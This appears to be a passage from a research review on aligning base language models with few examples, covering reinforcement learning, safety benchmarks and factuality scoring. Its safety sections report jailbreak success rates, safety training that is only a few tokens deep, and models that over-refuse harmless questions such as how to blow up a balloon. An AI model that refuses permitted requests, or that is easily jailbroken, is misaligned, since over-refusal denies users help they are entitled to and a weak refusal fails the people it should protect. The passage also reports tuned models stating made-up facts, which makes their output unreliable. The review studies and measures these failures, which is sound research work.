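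Both sides of the argument can be partly right, because they were partly arguing about different target scores. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can point to the half-kilobyte program that reaches 72.2%. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues are right that scores keep improving well beyond that point. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on this.

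By this measure, s1's 1,000 examples are not especially few. They contain 4.7 million tokens, about six times as many as LIMA's. If we assume, for illustration, that the model could compress them to one bit per token, the program would take up nearly 600 kilobytes, about a thousand times the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%.

The measure covers only the finished program, not the work of finding good examples or training a teacher. The lengths are upper bounds, because there may be shorter programs that nobody has found. The post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 also included GSM8K's training data, which could explain part of the sharp drop in program length on that test.

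### Eight wrong sums before reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested how good the SFT examples need to be when reinforcement learning follows. They used GSM8K and OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter base model.

They first inserted realistic mistakes into GSM8K's worked solutions, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step, and carried each mistake through to the end. They varied the type and position of the mistake, the share of examples affected, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 training sets, including one with no mistakes.

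After SFT on each set, they applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the better ones more likely. This stage always used GSM8K's original problems and correct final answers. In the main scores, a problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is right.

With correct examples, the model scored 43.6% after SFT and 60.7% after reinforcement learning. When every example contained a mistake, the average score after SFT fell to 13.8%, but reinforcement learning still raised it to about 60%. Across all the training sets, the score after SFT had almost no correlation with the final score. However, final scores barely differed between the sets, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

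Misra and colleagues then replaced the worked solutions with three-line addition problems that showed only the format. Eight examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to a final score of 69.3%, compared with 60.9% for eight with correct sums and 35.0% for reinforcement learning without SFT.

Training on incorrect sums is unlikely to teach a model arithmetic better than training on correct ones. The 8.4-point gap in favor of incorrect sums is too large to come from sampling 1,319 test questions, so it more likely reflects variation between training runs. The safer conclusion is that a few examples of the format help a great deal, whether or not their content is correct.

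Part of that help may be that the scoring software could read more of the model's answers. The software accepted only a number after a particular marker, and the model trained without SFT formatted its answers poorly. With 32 attempts per problem, that model reached 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the other methods.

The eight examples also did not produce the result alone, since reinforcement learning used 7,473 problems with known answers. The study covers one small model and one fairly easy dataset, so the result may not hold for AIME problems or models like Qwen2.5-32B.

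### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If reinforcement learning only makes an existing ability reliable, its results are much easier to square with the superficial alignment hypothesis than if it teaches models to solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

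pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Scores with a large number of attempts, *k*, therefore measure what a model can occasionally do, even if it almost always fails.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test that includes undergraduate science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made correct answers more likely but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation, by contrast, could widen that range.

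With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 12% chance of finding the right one in 128 tries. Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, so guessing doesn't explain the result there.

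Misra and colleagues disagree, arguing that reinforcement learning "independently discovers functional reasoning". Their best evidence is that a model trained on eight false sums solved 69.3% of GSM8K, an ability it can't have learned from those examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also contends that reinforcement learning with a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

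But the result with eight false sums doesn't show that the ability was new. OLMo-2-1B already solved 22.0% of GSM8K in a single attempt before any of this training, and a fair test would compare the model before and after the training over many attempts. The scores on extremely hard AIME problems don't settle the question either, because QwQ-32B's 3.1% is only one correct answer in 32 attempts, and R1's 9.4% is three.

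For now, Yue and colleagues have the stronger evidence, at least for the models and training methods they tested. But a base model that finds the right answer once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. A re-test of few-example methods should therefore report, for the base model, the few-example version and the version trained with reinforcement learning, both accuracy on a single attempt and pass@k.

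## Testing safety

Even if a model gives a harmful answer only once in a hundred attempts, the failure can be serious, because a user who wants that answer can ask again. A safety test therefore has to detect rare failures, and neither of the original studies used enough prompts to do this well.

Safety also involves several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. It should refuse openly harmful requests, such as how to make counterfeit money, and recognize harm that a request only implies. It should still answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless as an assistant. In a conversation, it should not give in when the user persists.

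### URIAL's safety scores

Half of the 200 harmful prompts in URIAL's test came from records of people trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. The other half came from MaliciousInstruct, a set of malicious requests. Lin and colleagues published these average safety ratings, out of 5:

| Prompt or version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare template, no examples | 1.57 | 1.50 | – |
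| Three plain examples, no rules | 1.97 | – | – |
| URIAL, one example | – | 4.88 | – |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.97 | – | 5.00 |
| Developer's tuned version | 5.00 (RLHF) | 5.00 (RLHF) | 4.75 (SFT) |

With eight examples, URIAL nearly matched the RLHF version of Llama-2-7B on safety, though its other ratings fell. One of the five added examples was about safety, and the others covered mathematics, coding, poetry and procedures.

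Llama-2-70B's score of 4.88 with the one-example prompt is more surprising, because the only example was the harmless question about renewable energy. The written rules, which forbid harmful content, probably account for most of the improvement over the bare template. Zhao and colleagues found that the rules made little difference, but their re-tests didn't cover safety.

An average rating also doesn't show how many answers were harmful. Llama-2-7B's average of 4.29 out of 5 means that its 200 answers lost about 142 points in total. As many as 35 answers could have received the lowest grade, which would be a serious safety problem, or 142 could have lost one point each, which might be a matter of wording. Even a perfect average leaves some doubt, because if a model gives no harmful answers to *n* prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 1.5% for 200 prompts.

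Singla and colleagues dropped the safety rating because every method scored near the top. They called the high scores a good sign that prompting alone can make models very safe, but the scores could equally mean that the prompts were too easy. The test also had no harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it couldn't show whether URIAL refuses too often. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-chat refused to help with a murder mystery. This suggests that URIAL may do better on such questions, but it's only one example.

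### LIMA's 30 sensitive prompts

Zhou and colleagues examined the effect of LIMA's 13 safety examples by checking its answers to 30 potentially sensitive test prompts. LIMA answered 24 safely (80%), but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused some requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit.

The usual formula for a confidence interval works badly with so few prompts. The Wilson interval is better:

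(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share of safe answers, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 63% to 90% for all the sensitive prompts and 31% to 83% for the malicious ones.

These intervals are wide. If the test prompts are typical, LIMA very probably gives unsafe answers to at least one malicious request in six, and the true rate could be as high as two in three. We can't tell from this test how much the 13 safety examples helped, because Zhou and colleagues didn't report results for a version of LIMA without them. They also collected answers to the same prompts from RLHF models such as DaVinci003, but didn't report how many were safe.

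It's unclear whether anyone has run URIAL or LIMA on the safety benchmarks now in common use. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (2024) is mainly about misuse, but it tests URIAL on 240 malicious questions as a comparison method. The nearest evidence on LIMA's approach comes from experiments that train base models on about as many examples as LIMA used, but different ones.

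### A small safety dataset on base models

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. They drew the general examples at random from a cleaned version of Alpaca, so the data was less carefully selected than LIMA's, but it included about 20 times as many safety examples.

The safety examples came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a dataset by Bianchi and colleagues (2024). According to Kim and Kim, that study had already reported that safety-tuned models may reject harmless requests, often with generic refusals. Kim and Kim suspected that the form of the training answers was part of the cause. Most answers began with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explained the danger. Kim and Kim rewrote these answers in several forms and trained a separate model on each.

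The table shows the share of MaliciousInstruct requests that each model complied with, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest that it properly answered:

| Safety answers used in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless (%) | Mistral-7B-v0.3, harmful (%) | Mistral-7B-v0.3, harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then explanation | 2 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
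| Explanation, with refusal at the end | 4 | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| Refusal only | 2 | 48 | 1 | 56 |
| Explanation only | 6 | 71 | 6 | 75 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 5 | 80 | 8 | 83 |

With the standard form, 256 safety examples were enough to make both models refuse nearly all the openly harmful requests. But the Llama model failed to properly answer 61% of the harmless questions. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and warned about potential harm. Removing the stock refusal from the training answers roughly halved these failures.

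Kim and Kim think that a stock refusal teaches a model to react to alarming words, while an explanation makes it focus on what the user wants. The result for explanations that name the requested act fits this idea. However, Mistral's compliance with malicious requests also rose from 0% to between 6% and 8%, which may be too much for some uses. Their judge model counted partial or overly cautious answers to harmless questions as failures, so not every failure was an outright refusal.

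These results suggest that the wording of LIMA's 13 safety answers may matter as well as their number, because those answers also combine a refusal with an explanation. URIAL's example answer about torturing a friend comforts the user and explains the ethical problem instead of using a stock line. Kim and Kim report that explanation-only examples also help when they appear in a prompt, which is some evidence that URIAL's style is good.

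The models did much worse on four harder benchmarks that Kim and Kim also used. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With the standard form of refusal, the average failure rate was 21% for Llama and 16% for Mistral, though the same models had complied with at most 2% of MaliciousInstruct's requests. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on that kind of prompt, which made up half of URIAL's safety test, and still fail often on other kinds.

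The experiment doesn't include the developers' own tuned versions, so it can't show whether RLHF would have done better on either kind of error.

### Why safety training can be shallow

Whether a model refuses usually depends on how its answer starts, because it will probably continue what it has begun, whether that is a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" or a helpful answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) raises the concern that safety training may change little beyond this opening.

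*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* contains a formula that helps explain why this might happen. Let *S* be the probability that a model's answer is safe. For a small change to the model, the change in *S* is approximately

ΔS ≈ Σ *P* × *q* × (1 − *q*) × *d*,

averaged over prompts, where the sum covers every possible partial answer. *P* is the probability that the model starts its answer that way, and *q* is the probability that an answer with this start ends up safe. The last term, *d*, measures how far the change moves the model towards next tokens that are typical of safe answers and away from those typical of unsafe ones.

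The product *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when *q* is 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 when *q* is 99% or 1%. The same push on the next token therefore has about 25 times less effect once the answer is almost certain to be safe or unsafe. Training on refusals can raise the overall safety score by changing the first few tokens, with little effect on how the model continues after an unsafe start.

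The few-example methods may be especially prone to this. Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL changed a base model's next-token probabilities mainly at the start of an answer, although they tested ordinary questions rather than harmful ones. LIMA's fine-tuning may also change the probabilities later in the answer, as SFT on three examples did in the same study. But with only 13 safety examples, LIMA had little chance to learn how to recover from a bad start.

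RLHF models can also lose their safety training easily. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two such models on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. On 520 harmful instructions, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 5.2% for Llama-2-7B-chat. These rates are rough because the researchers identified harmful answers by keyword search. Still, anyone who fine-tunes an already tuned model on a small dataset should retest its safety.

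### A thousand safety examples for reasoning models

The small reasoning datasets show a similar problem. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), versions of s1 with 3 and 14 billion parameters complied with about 90% of the harmful requests in one standard set. The reasoning models in the study could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify them, but this rarely stopped them from helping. The researchers blame training that teaches a model to understand a problem and then immediately solve it.

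Each example in a dataset by In and colleagues shows the model restating the request, judging whether it is harmful, and then either stopping or solving the problem. Training the 14-billion-parameter s1 model on 1,000 such examples cut its average rate of harmful answers from 90% to 7% across six tests that included jailbreaks. Its average score on mathematics and coding fell only from 65.9% to 64.8%. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the model could already recognise harm and needed little training to act on it.

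In and colleagues also tested STAR-1, an earlier set of about 1,000 examples that *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes as compact, diverse and filtered. They applied it to five models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The models' average rates of harmful answers fell from 70–84% to 18–23%. The content of the examples matters more here than their number, since the 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 21% after training on STAR-1 but 70% after training on SafeChain, a dataset of 40,000 examples.

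However, the averages combine very different results for plain and disguised requests. STAR-1 reduced harmful answers to about 12% or less on the two sets of plain requests, but the rate stayed between 42% and 52% on one set of jailbreaks. The models also over-refused after STAR-1 training, with the smallest refusing 64% of XSTest's harmless questions and the largest refusing 10%.

#### How many harmless examples to include

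In and colleagues' own dataset contained about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. They varied the number of harmless examples and, separately, the size of the whole dataset. These are the results for two of the models trained on R1's outputs:

| Training data | 7B, harmful answers (%) | 7B, harmless questions refused (%) | 8B, harmful answers (%) | 8B, harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
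| No harmless examples | 2.3 | 84.4 | 1.6 | 84.8 |
| 10 harmless examples | 5.6 | 78.0 | 2.1 | 52.0 |
| 50 harmless examples | 11.2 | 51.6 | 3.7 | 25.2 |
| 100 harmless examples (standard set of 1,000) | 14.3 | 31.6 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| 500 harmless examples | 73.4 | 2.0 | 73.8 | 0.8 |
| Larger set, 3,000 examples in total | 10.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

The model without harmless examples appeared the safest of all on harmful requests, but it also refused more than four-fifths of the harmless questions, which a test using only harmful requests would have missed. With 500 harmless examples, the model refused almost none of the harmless questions but lost most of the safety gain.

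The set of 3,000 was the only one to do well on both kinds of question. In and colleagues suggest that its wider variety of harmful and harmless requests explains this. This seems plausible, and it limits what one can conclude from the success of small safety datasets. A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, but it seems to need more to learn when to refuse. None of these experiments started from a base model, so LIMA could need a different number of examples.

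#### Implied harm and pressure over several turns

Some harmful aims only become clear when a model combines several pieces of information. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests this by spreading the information over a long text. STAR-1 and SafePATH, another safety method for reasoning models, made a 7-billion-parameter model safer on this test, but it still refused inferred harm less often than explicit harm. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and 41.2% with SafePATH. STAR-1's rate is fairly close to the 30% that In and colleagues found for a model of the same size, so the high rate is unlikely to be due only to one team's setup.

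In and colleagues also ran conversations in which the pressure grew over several turns. The original reasoning models eventually gave harmful answers in 52.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% after STAR-1 and 15% after training on In and colleagues' examples. So safety training on single requests also helped in these conversations. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 conversations per method. With so few, the difference between 22.5% and 15% could easily be due to chance.

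URIAL might resist harmful requests less well over several turns than in a single request, because the model treats earlier turns as further examples. If one answer is slightly too permissive, it becomes part of the pattern that the model continues. URIAL's MT-Bench tests can't show whether this happens, since they scored answer quality and not resistance to harmful requests.

### How safe are fully tuned models?

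Full post-training doesn't guarantee robust safety either. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families, using about 22,000 prompts and many kinds of attack. They ranked each model by its results under the attacks that worked best against it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B ranked safest, while the Mistral-v0.3, Seed-OSS and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families were the most vulnerable.

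Newer models were not always safer. Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct and GLM-4.5-Air, both from 2025, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from July 2024. The models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs were consistently less safe than the models they started from. Li and colleagues conclude that post-training can reduce safety when developers use it mainly to improve other abilities.

Models that rarely failed on ordinary harmful prompts could still be vulnerable to attack. One class of attack increased the success rate 3.4 times on average, and from 0.6% to 96.5% on Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. Li and colleagues also tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warn that some features of commercial services leave them open to similar attacks.

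Which tuned model URIAL is compared with matters at least as much for safety as for chat quality. URIAL scored higher on safety than Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, but a later Mistral release is among the weakest models in Li and colleagues' comparison, so the higher score doesn't show that URIAL is safe.

### Running a fairer safety test

A re-test should report the rates of harmful answers and of refusals on harmless questions separately. It also needs far more prompts than LIMA's 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models with failure rates of 2% and 5%, testers need about 580 harmful prompts if the models' failures are unrelated, and fewer if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

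*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) provides a good procedure to follow. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning run five times with different random seeds, then tested every resulting model on 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. A few-example method needs this kind of repetition because a small training set or a handful of examples can produce quite different models or answers by chance.

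Keyword searches are a poor way to score few-example methods. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But Kim and Kim's explanation-only models refuse without any such phrase, and URIAL's example also encourages softer refusals. A keyword search could count these safe answers as harmful. A judge model that scores the whole answer is better, if people check a sample of its verdicts.

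Testers also need to check that the answers make sense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models that answered safety questions incoherently, which made the safety verdicts unreliable. Ponce and Etchegoyhen saw a similar problem with URIAL, where using 24 examples made a small EuroLLM model's ratings collapse on everything except safety. Nonsense is rarely harmful, so a model that produces it can look very safe. Reporting the share of coherent answers alongside the safety score would show when this happens.

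## Testing long-form factuality

In URIAL's own test, GPT-4 rated the answers from two of the three base models as more factual than those from their tuned versions. Lin and colleagues published these ratings, out of 5:

| Base model | Bare, simple template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.50 | 4.29 |

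URIAL raised the factuality rating in the first column by about a point on both Llama models, even though its prompt contains almost nothing about the topics of the test questions and the weights stay the same. Some of this gain may be real, since a bare base model tends to ramble and can invent things. But because these ratings are overall impressions, GPT-4 may also have rated tidy answers as more factual, and even a small bias like this could account for URIAL's leads of 0.11 and 0.21.

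Length can't explain why URIAL beat tuning on both models. Llama-2-70B wrote a third fewer words with URIAL than after tuning, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. But Mistral-7B wrote more words with URIAL (186 against 155), and GPT-4 still rated its URIAL responses higher.

Lin and colleagues also cite the tuned Mistral-7B's mistake about Facebook's name change as a sign that tuning makes models forget facts. One wrong answer doesn't prove forgetting, since the model might answer a differently worded question correctly. Testers would need to ask many questions, each in several wordings, and count both the facts that only the untuned model got right and those that only the tuned model got right.

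### Checking an answer claim by claim

The stricter approach is to split an answer into separate claims and look each one up. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, did this for biographies. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, for example, and each can be true or false independently. The score for an answer *y* is

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y),

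and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it responds to. The usual test asks for biographies of 183 people and checks them against Wikipedia.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this measure: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, the source doesn't contradict itself, and every claim is equally important. The last is plainly a simplification, because naming the wrong profession lowers the score no more than getting the year of a minor award wrong.

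FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, so it does not penalize a model for leaving information out or refusing to answer. Huang and Chen (2024) point out in *FactAlign* that a model could get a very high precision score by making only the one statement it is surest of.

LongFact, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, covers more subjects and comes with a measure that rewards detail. It has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Its scoring method, SAFE, uses a language model and a search engine:

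1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Drop claims that aren't relevant to the prompt.
4. Search the web for evidence and decide whether it supports each remaining claim.

If *S* of an answer's *T* claims have support, then

P = S / T,

R_K = min(1, S / K),

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K).

*P* is precision. *R_K* is a proxy for recall, or coverage, and *K* is the number of correct claims that counts as a complete answer. With *K* or fewer correct claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). Correct claims beyond *K* do not improve coverage.

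The number *K* does not reflect which facts matter, so a biography could reach full coverage with trivia. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a measure of recall that accounts for importance.

### Base models against tuned ones

The most useful comparison comes from *FLAME* by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind URIAL. They gave the Llama-2-70B base model five example biographies in its prompt and had it write about the 183 people. They also tested the base model after SFT on 3,200 human-written answers, that SFT model after preference training with DPO, and Meta's own Llama-2-chat. The last two columns below, which are not from the paper, apply the F1@K formula to the average numbers of true and false claims, so they only approximate the result of scoring each biography separately.

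| Version of Llama-2-70B | FActScore (%) | True claims | False claims | F1@20 (%) | F1@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 63 | 24 |
| SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 61 | 29 |
| SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 58 | 31 |
| Llama-2-chat (RLHF) | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 | 52 | 28 |

The base model was the most precise, and Llama-2-chat, which had the most tuning, was the least precise. The 20-point gap between them over 183 biographies is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 2.4-point gap between SFT and DPO could be. The tuned versions stated more true facts than the base model, but also more false ones. Llama-2-chat added about 8 true claims and 30 false ones per biography, so only about one in five of its extra claims was true.

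Whether the base model ranks first depends on how much detail the user wants. With *K* at 20, its precision is 15.3 / 28.8, or 53%, and its coverage is 15.3 / 20, or 77%, which gives it the highest F1, 63%. Llama-2-chat has full coverage but a precision of only 35%, so its F1 is 52%. Llama-2-chat overtakes the base model at a *K* of about 43. With *K* at 100, the base model covers just 15% of the target and ranks last.

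Huang and Chen trained their model with *K* = 100, while a 2026 re-test discussed below scored biographies with *K* = 20. A short biography is unlikely to contain 100 separate facts, so the lower value seems closer to what most readers want. Testers should report scores at several values of *K*, along with the counts of true and false claims.

A second study, *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), supports the same conclusion and uses LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B. With a few examples in its prompt, that model scored 55.9% on biographies, with 16.6 claims in each. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 41.3%, with 64.9 claims in each. Cutting the chat model's answers to ten sentences raised its score only to 42.7%, so length alone doesn't seem to explain its lower score. However, the two models had different pretraining. The same table lists an earlier score of 58.7%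 for ChatGPT, which was also trained with human feedback. Preference training evidently doesn't rule out good precision, though ChatGPT's base model may have known more.

#### How far this supports URIAL

These results are good evidence that a base model with examples can be more precise than a tuned one, but weaker evidence about URIAL, because the base models saw examples written for the task and the tuned models did not. Examples largely determine answer length. URIAL's are long, friendly answers on other subjects, so they might lead a base model to write longer and riskier biographies. Giving the tuned models the same five biographies would show how much of the gap in precision comes from the examples.

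The test checks claims against Wikipedia, so a true claim that isn't there counts as false. A detailed answer is likely to contain more of these claims, so some of the 43.6 claims counted as false for Llama-2-chat may be true.

Biographies may also not be typical, because preference training doesn't lower precision on every kind of question. Lin, Gao and colleagues tested the tuned versions, but not the base model, on factual questions from AlpacaEval. DPO raised the share of true claims from 38.6% to 41.6%, and Llama-2-chat scored 39.3%.

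### LIMA's examples, checked claim by claim

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested LIMA's data directly by fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on it. They had the resulting model write 500 biographies and describe 500 things that have no Wikipedia page. The model got 44.4% of its claims right in the biographies and 77.4% in the descriptions.

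They then combined LIMA's examples with different amounts of LFRQA, a collection of long, human-written answers full of specialist knowledge. They had GPT-4o compare the helpfulness of the biographies with that of the LIMA-only model's biographies, and instructed it to ignore correctness.

| Share of LFRQA used | True claims, LFRQA only (%) | True claims, with LIMA (%) | Helpfulness, LFRQA only | Helpfulness, with LIMA |
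|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5 | 51.0 | 22.1 | 34.7 |
| 40% | 53.4 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 44.3 | 16.8 | 30.1 |
| 100% | 50.2 | 46.8 | 15.6 | 26.3 |

LIMA's examples made the biographies more helpful and less accurate every time. Accuracy on the things without Wikipedia pages also fell, by 0.7 to 5.1 points. This is a problem for the idea that careful examples only teach style, since the style they teach seems to include stating details the model hasn't learned.

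The experiment doesn't show whether LIMA does better or worse than RLHF, because it includes neither a preference-trained model nor the bare base model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.1% of the claims in biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's tuned version of the same base model, had support. Comparing the results across the two studies would put LIMA's data 9 points ahead, but that comparison may not be reliable.

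But the two teams used different fact-checkers. Wu and colleagues' checker could use its own knowledge as well as retrieved text, while Amatya and colleagues' checker required support from search results. When Amatya and colleagues switched from web search to Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. A 9-point difference between papers is therefore not evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

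Training on LIMA's data doesn't seem to erase a model's knowledge. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), it raised Llama-2-7B's average on four standard benchmarks from 53.1% to 55.9%. On such benchmarks, a model mostly chooses among given answers, whereas in a biography it also has to decide what to mention and when to stop.

### Why tuning can add false claims

One explanation is that the training answers contain facts the base model never learned. Training on such answers may teach a model to produce specific-sounding details whether or not it knows them. Wu and colleagues found an example in LIMA, where an answer about the migration of glial cells in the brain cites a specialist paper from 2009.

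*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with short questions. The researchers classed a fact as unknown if the base model never gave the right answer, however they sampled it, and built training sets with different shares of unknown facts. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, training on unknown facts for 20 or more passes could cause severe hallucination (made-up false statements), and stopping before five passes could limit the damage. Wu and colleagues still saw harm after three passes. The original LIMA model came from between the fifth and tenth pass, so the same harm could well have affected it.

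Lin, Gao and colleagues ran a striking experiment on Llama-2-7B. With a few examples in its prompt, the base model's biographies scored 39.1%. When the model could also consult retrieved documents, they scored 55.4%. It seems obvious that the second set would make better training data, but the opposite was true:

| Training for Llama-2-7B | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | 39.1 |
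| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 37.9 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieved documents | 35.7 |
| DPO that preferred the retrieval-based biographies to the model's own | 23.5 |
| DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 |

Models trained on the more accurate biographies were less accurate, probably because those biographies contained facts the models hadn't already learned, so they learned to write as if they could look things up.

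Base models may be especially prone to this. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) fine-tuned base and tuned versions of two models on either known or unknown facts. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of data widened during training and was larger for the base models.

URIAL avoids this risk because it doesn't train the model, so its examples can't add unfamiliar facts to the weights. They could still encourage the model to state details confidently.

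The other explanation is that preference training rewards length. Judges and reward models tend to score detailed answers higher, and once a model has used up the facts it learned, it can add more detail only by guessing. In the 70B experiment, DPO made the biographies 22% longer and the AlpacaEval answers 64% longer. The DPO version beat the SFT version in 72.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons, but its biographies were slightly less accurate. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the DPO version wrote a detailed biography with many false claims.

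Developers know about both problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes post-training data that Meta generated to train the model to answer questions within its knowledge and refuse those it is uncertain about. This training may not carry over to long answers. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the tuned 8B model declined to answer 81% of the short questions in SimpleQA, a hard factual quiz, but about two-thirds of the claims in the biographies it wrote lacked support.

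### Training for factuality

The FLAME method tries to correct for any precision lost in ordinary tuning, during both SFT and DPO. For questions that need a factual answer, it uses the base model's own answers for SFT and adds preference pairs ranked by the share of true claims for DPO. The resulting Llama-2-70B scored 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% after ordinary SFT and DPO, and followed instructions about equally well. The base model with five examples scored higher, at 53.1%, but stated 15.3 true facts per biography, compared with 25.9 for the FLAME version.

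Several teams have since tried reinforcement learning. KnowRL gives a model a higher reward for abstaining than for answering wrongly. FactGRPO combines rewards for precision, detail and relevance, and FAITH first estimates whether the model has the knowledge needed to answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a related approach to Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and measures precision, recall and win rate.

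Amatya and colleagues re-tested five of these methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. For FLAME, they reproduced the gain in factuality, but the win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.7% instead of 51.2%, so improving accuracy did seem to reduce helpfulness.

Amatya and colleagues also applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the results in the same way. No method gave a substantial improvement. The paper calls this starting model "base", but Meta had already tuned it, so the results are weak evidence about true base models. The researchers trained each version only once, and often for less time than the original teams had, which may partly explain the lack of substantial improvement.

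FAITH's results show that precision alone can be badly misleading. It had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, because it answered with a single short sentence containing 0.4 supported claims on average. FactGRPO's reward had a different flaw. It gave credit for true claims even when they were irrelevant to the question, and about 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such padding.

#### Fact-checkers make mistakes too

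Amatya and colleagues found that scoring choices changed the results more than any training method did. They used VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims but, unlike SAFE, doesn't check their relevance. Dropping irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on factual questions from AlpacaEval. Changing *K* changed F1 by more than 10 points for identical answers. When they scored the same answers twice, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

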